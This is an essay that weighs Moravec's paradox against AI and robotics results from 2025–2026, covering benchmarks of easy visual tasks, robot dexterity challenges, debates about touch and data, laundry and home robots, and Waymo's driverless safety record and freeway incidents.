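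Where a task falls in the grid also depends on what "hard" means. Searching the web is hard for a person only because reading billions of pages would take too long, while soccer counts as easy even though children practise it for years. Someone who measured difficulty by training time would sort these tasks differently. So the survey Narayanan describes would need an agreed measure of difficulty before it could confirm or refute the slogan.

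### Proofs and freelance work

In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open domains, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". He suggested that the obstacle might be a lack of verifiers, or quick and reliable ways to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly and reliably.

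AI made major progress in mathematics during 2026. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems, in late 2024, models solved 2% of them. Claude Fable had reached 90% by the summer of 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a review of AI in mathematical discovery. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also cites computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that in December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample.

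Mathematics fits Narayanan's explanation in one respect, because its results can be verified. Every FrontierMath answer is a single exact number, and software can check a formal proof line by line. But the theorem provers of the 1960s had the same advantage, and Newell described how the number of possible inferences overwhelmed them, so a domain with complete rules can still be very hard. Machines reached research mathematics only after they had learned from huge amounts of text and practised on problems with checkable answers.

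The Remote Labor Index is a better test of open domains. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, and freelance jobs are more self-contained than a court case or a research programme. Narayanan was right that AI could not yet replace experts in such work, but a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes "very much unsolved" look dated.

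### Tests built from easy tasks

Several groups have built tests from tasks that people find easy. One of these, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what each action does and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. Within eight months this seemingly fundamental gap had largely closed. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

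Humanity's First Exam (Kelly et al.) tests how reliably models do simple things. Its questions include how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants of a question. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

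Narayanan's objection applies fully to this exam. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would seem absurd to a human reader, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The selection may also have affected the share of errors due to vision.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children. Its 388 questions, modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, involve tracing a line through a tangle, spotting the odd shape out or counting stacked blocks. In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. On counting blocks, where the adults made no mistakes, Gemini scored 20.5%. Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version. Gemini did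 better than the three-year-olds and about 20 points worse than the six-year-olds, while most other models fell below the three-year-olds. Chen and colleagues think that models lose detail by turning shapes into words. A model that describes a curve's route step by step, instead of following it by eye as a person does, often switches to the wrong line at a crossing.

Newer models still have trouble with pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests inferences that people make from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody has stopped running after a bus. In October 2026, people scored 93.1% and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Guo and colleagues traced 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferences about what the picture did not show, and only 5% to faulty logic. Letting models crop and enlarge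 the pictures raised the best score to 59.3% on a subset of the questions, but hardly reduced mistakes about depth.

Guo and colleagues report that reviewers had to agree unanimously on each answer, and that only 522 of 3,466 draft questions were kept. Because these selection rules depend on agreement among people, the result is less vulnerable to Narayanan's objection than Humanity's First Exam is, although discarding questions on which people disagree also raises the human score. The gap between people and models is shrinking quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 44.6%.

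These tests support a narrower version of Moravec's contrast, that models are much worse at judging shape, depth and position than at reasoning in words. They do not test his 1988 observation directly, because a one-year-old cannot solve a maze on paper or explain why somebody missed a bus, and uses vision mainly to move about and handle things.

### Erdil's forecast after two years

Narayanan also says that the paradox cannot predict which problems AI will solve next. Erdil's December 2024 forecast that AI would automate research and software before manual trades is a fair test of that claim. He also expected AI to take over early the writing of novels, music, digital art and the parts of senior management that can be done remotely. He did not consider all in-person work safe, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

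So far the predicted order has held, in programming as well as mathematics. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers there still direct and review the work, so AI has taken over much of the task but has not yet replaced the job. No robot has taken over a comparable share of plumbing or car repair.

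The success does not show that Erdil's reasons were right. He relied on the evolutionary argument and on the abundance of training data for skills such as programming. Narayanan's point about verifiers would also explain success in mathematics and software, because a proof checker or a test suite can grade an attempt immediately. Law would be a better test of the two explanations, because legal reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms and has an enormous written record, but there is no quick way to tell a good legal argument from a bad one. Early automation of legal work would support Erdil's explanation over Narayanan's, and a long delay would do the opposite.

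Narayanan also calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will stay hard. People used to cite computer vision as proof of the paradox just as confidently, but stopped once deep learning made object recognition work.

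## What robots can and cannot do in 2025 and 2026

Robotics companies are now applying to movement the kind of learning that made object recognition work, but with far fewer examples.

### From demonstrations to movements

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Its developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text on the web what a teapot looks like and that people fill teapots with water. They then train it on recordings of robots at work. Benjie Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) that an operator makes these recordings by steering the robot by remote control, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, and repeating a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Training adjusts the model's weights until its output for each camera image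 is close to what the operator did next. Developers usually train the model first on many tasks and many robots, then on a smaller set of demonstrations of the task they want.

Nearly all policies output positions, such as the angle each joint should reach next, according to the survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026). One pass through a large model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, too slow to guide an arm step by step. Many policies therefore predict the next half-second to two seconds of positions at once, and the robot moves through them while the model computes the next batch. A conventional control program compares each joint's position with its target up to 1,000 times a second and sets the motor's force. If an object slips in the middle of a batch, the policy cannot respond until the next one. Because the force depends on how far the joint is from its target, an arm that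 meets an obstacle pushes harder until something gives way or the motor reaches its limit.

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable store of recorded movements. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that people don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone can do it and nobody knows how to describe it. So an operator has to produce each demonstration in real time. Zhang and Deng write that developers have pooled over a million recorded movements from dozens of robots. At 30 seconds each, a million recordings would total about 8,300 hours, or less than a year of continuous movement.

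### Holson's fifteen tasks

Holson, a roboticist at Robust.AI, thought in September 2025 that this way of training had four limits. Operators could not feel the forces on the robot's wrists and had little control over individual fingers, and the robots had no sense of touch and were accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots can fold towels despite those limits, because pinching cloth takes little force and a centimetre's error does no harm. Holson proposed fifteen household tasks that he expected to be beyond them. A robot had to do the task by itself, filmed without cuts and shown at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as he did.

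Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds robot policies, answered in December 2025. The ticks mark the tasks it demonstrated:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door ✓ |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt ✓ | Turn a sock inside out ✓ | Hang up a dress shirt and fasten a button |
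| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels ✓ | Make a peanut butter sandwich ✓ | Unlock a door with a key ✓ |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag ✓ | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge ✓ | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand ✓ | Wash a greasy pan ✓ |

The company trained its existing policy further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of demonstrations. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. These are the company's own demonstrations and figures, and it describes the policies as often inconsistent. But the company did not choose the tasks, which makes the result more informative than most demonstrations. For comparison, it gave an ordinary vision-language model the task-specific training without the earlier training on robots. That model completed none of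 the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average.

The robot's hardware could not do two of the gold-medal tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules forbid. The key task was slightly easier than Holson intended, because the robot picked the key up from a table instead of catching it and turning it in one hand.

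Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and only vision for sensing. He had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots had none. He had expected the hardest tasks to take up to 18 months. He cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

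He then set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. A robot has to separate an egg yolk using the shell, put a cover on a duvet, throw a yo-yo and sort a hand of five cards without showing it to an opponent. Several tasks, such as catching a thrown egg, require speed. In another, the robot must clean every trace of ketchup off a counter, because readers had suspected that the first robots were waving the sponge around without cleaning much. Holson judged that robots had reached "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". That is older than the one-year-old in Moravec's sentence, but Holson was describing tasks that engineers had trained the robots to do, while a child can handle a new object without hours of demonstrations.

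### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, who works with Holson at Robust.AI, had predicted in September 2025 that this kind of training would fail. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts from the three great successes of learning from raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition, for instance, uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed to compress voices while keeping them intelligible. Touch has no such history, because nobody has worked out how to record, store and replay it.

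Brooks then argues that people depend on touch for skilled handwork. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work, were collecting the wrong data.

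Physical Intelligence's results three months later count against part of this argument. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread giving way under the knife, and a policy can learn to judge force from those changes. Vision can therefore replace touch in some tasks that experts thought required it. The match experiment also fits this conclusion better than it fits Brooks's, since the woman did light the match. She had learned the skill with touch and then suddenly lost that sense, so her fumbling shows how much she relied on it. It doesn't show that a hand without touch could never learn the skill. Brooks himself notes that language models became fluent without the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need.

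His broader claim still holds, because it concerned the full range of human handwork, and a 52% success rate on selected tasks falls far short of that. Cameras also can't replace touch where they can't see, such as inside a bag. When a reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently, he replied that she could not reach into a pocket she cannot see into and pull out the right object. Touch is faster than vision, too: Zhang and Deng report that a person's grip tightens on a slipping object within about 75 milliseconds, before the person could correct it by sight. No artificial sensor yet matches skin in resolution, speed and range of force together.

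Robot hands are improving. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a hand from the Chinese company Agilink that split silk strands, threaded a needle and stitched after training with a master embroiderer. This was a company demonstration of a single craft.

### Demonstrations and daily work

Films of robots are poor evidence of what robots can do, as Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, explains. A company may show the one success in a hundred attempts, set up the scene to avoid whatever its robot cannot handle, or edit the film to make the robot look faster. Newman suggests asking which difficulties a demonstration leaves out:

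- **Hands:** a human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways. Some robot hands have more joints, but none combines this with human strength, sensitivity and durability.
- **Vision:** a robot has to find an object in a crowded scene and judge where to grasp it.
- **Planning:** getting a spice bottle from the back of a shelf means deciding what to move first, and a stuck bolt or a child running into the kitchen calls for a new plan.
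- **Context:** a helper in a nursing home needs to know whether a resident's unsteady step is normal or the start of a fall.

Newman adds that robots lack the huge stores of existing data that helped language models with planning and context.

Folding laundry has the best figures for reliability and speed, though most come from the companies that sell the robots. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a research robot from Berkeley and Karlsruhe folded an item in under two minutes with 93% success. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French company Gobano that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. It succeeded 99.5% of the time at 68% of a human worker's pace, but it folded only white towels.

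An earlier robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and at 60% of human speed, according to The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*. At 800 napkins, that is one every 108 seconds, which implies that a human would take about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison understated human speed. At a trade fair in January 2026, a reporter watched Dyna's robot make up to five attempts to catch a corner of cloth, according to heise's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*.

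Homes are harder for robots than laundries because every room and every pile of clothes is different. In autumn 2026 Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, put its wheeled robot Memo into 20 homes it had never been in. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo did 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments and that it worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that a policy can carry one skill into unfamiliar surroundings, but the 99.8% figure doesn't measure how well or how fast Memo folded. Another home robot, from Weave Robotics, needs 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). A dry cleaner quoted by Michigan Public estimated that a person takes about 20 minutes to fold an average load.

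Robots are much less reliable when they attempt a range of chores. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that a policy from Figure succeeded at 56% of tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It succeeded 67% of the time at making beds and 40% at tidying toys. Most robots that earn money do narrower work. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes from trailers and containers and now move about 800,000 a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

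Robots have improved more at walking than at housework. Scientific American reported that humanoid robots beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 and later Usain Bolt's sprint record, but that similar machines may fail at folding laundry. Brooks told the magazine that people wrongly infer general competence from one performance. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin attributes the progress in walking to better hardware and policies that learn to walk in simulation. He also says that no humanoid robot can yet replace a person in ordinary surroundings, and that a robot on wheels is usually the better choice.

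### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest example of machines doing sensorimotor work at scale. Moravec's Cart needed five hours to cross a room, while Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths.

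Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from older miles may not describe its current cars. Remote staff also help cars that have trouble. Both facts make the comparison with human drivers less precise, but the 82% difference could be off by a lot and still be large.

Waymo's driverless cars still fail in situations that most drivers would handle. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides across the country. The company had offered these rides in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its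 self-driving cars*). Waymo had already paused them in May after similar incidents and made corrections, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the recent incidents. They show that cars with a good average safety record can still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation.

Success with self-driving cars transfers only partly to household robots. A car has a few controls, and its main task is to avoid touching anything. A robot that washes a pan has to coordinate many joints while pressing, gripping and scrubbing.

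### Why handling objects is still hard

The age of a skill is a poor guide to how soon machines will acquire it, although Physical Intelligence repeats Moravec's evolutionary explanation. Walking on land is hundreds of millions of years older than household tasks such as spreading peanut butter with a knife, yet robots now walk and run far better than they do housework. Walking is easier to practise in simulation, so training examples are easier to generate.

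Poor hands and sensors directly explain some failures, such as the shirt sleeve and the orange. They explain much less about why robots complete other tasks only half the time. Robots learn these tasks from demonstrations in which a person operates the machine, so a person can do them with the same gripper and without feeling what it touches. In those cases, the policy lacks the operator's judgement. Computing hardware also limits robots, because a policy has to respond quickly, ideally on a processor the robot can carry. This is a milder form of Moravec's claim about computation.

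The demand for reliability mainly explains the delay between a demonstration and a product. If a chore has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the chore only about 60% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better, and Gobano describes this ability as central to its towel robot. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. The demand for reliability cannot explain why robots fail half of their attempts in a company's own tests.

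Scarce data explains more of the evidence. Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as a statement about missing data, and its comparison model, which had no earlier training on robots, completed no tasks. Holson estimates that each step towards working in new surroundings takes about ten times as much data. Sunday is trying to collect data more cheaply. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) describes a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make and records people doing chores without a robot.

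Zhang and Deng argue that more data is not enough. They blame the design of the policies, because a seven-year-old who has learned with a single body can open an unfamiliar drawer at the first attempt, while policies trained on a million recordings cannot. Their comparison understates the child's advantages. A seven-year-old has been awake for about 30,000 hours, while a million half-minute recordings would provide only about 8,300, and the child starts with a brain that evolution has partly prepared. But most of the child's waking hours did not involve drawers, and current policies are poor at reusing what they have learned elsewhere, so design may well matter too.

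Robots can also fail at reasoning. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies in simulated rooms, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of eight tasks. In one task, a policy had to pick up an object by the appropriate part, such as a hot pan by its handle. The best policy did this in 26.6% of attempts. When the researchers accepted a grip anywhere on the object, success rates roughly doubled. Explicitly telling the policy to use the handle made little difference. The policies could often lift the pan but did not turn the instruction into the right grasp.

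Clutter caused a similar problem. With five or more other objects nearby, success fell by more than half, mostly because the robot reached for the wrong object. The gripper was capable of every task, since the researchers kept only scenes that a planning program with complete information could solve using the same arm. They suspect the training data is the cause. In a sample of the recordings used to train all five policies, fewer than a fifth had four or more objects close to the target, and the instructions almost never mentioned which part to hold. Simulation is an imperfect substitute for a real kitchen, but the policies ranked in the same order in tests with real robots.

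One task resembled Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old. A ball disappeared under one of two mugs, and the robot had to lift the right one. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that babies begin to search for hidden objects at around eight to twelve months. The policies almost never succeeded, because they had no memory of earlier images. Guru and colleagues then used one model to identify the correct mug and a separate policy to grasp it. This system succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 17% when it chose a mug at random. Even with perfect choices, it would have succeeded only about 35% of the time, because the robot usually failed to lift the mug it had chosen.
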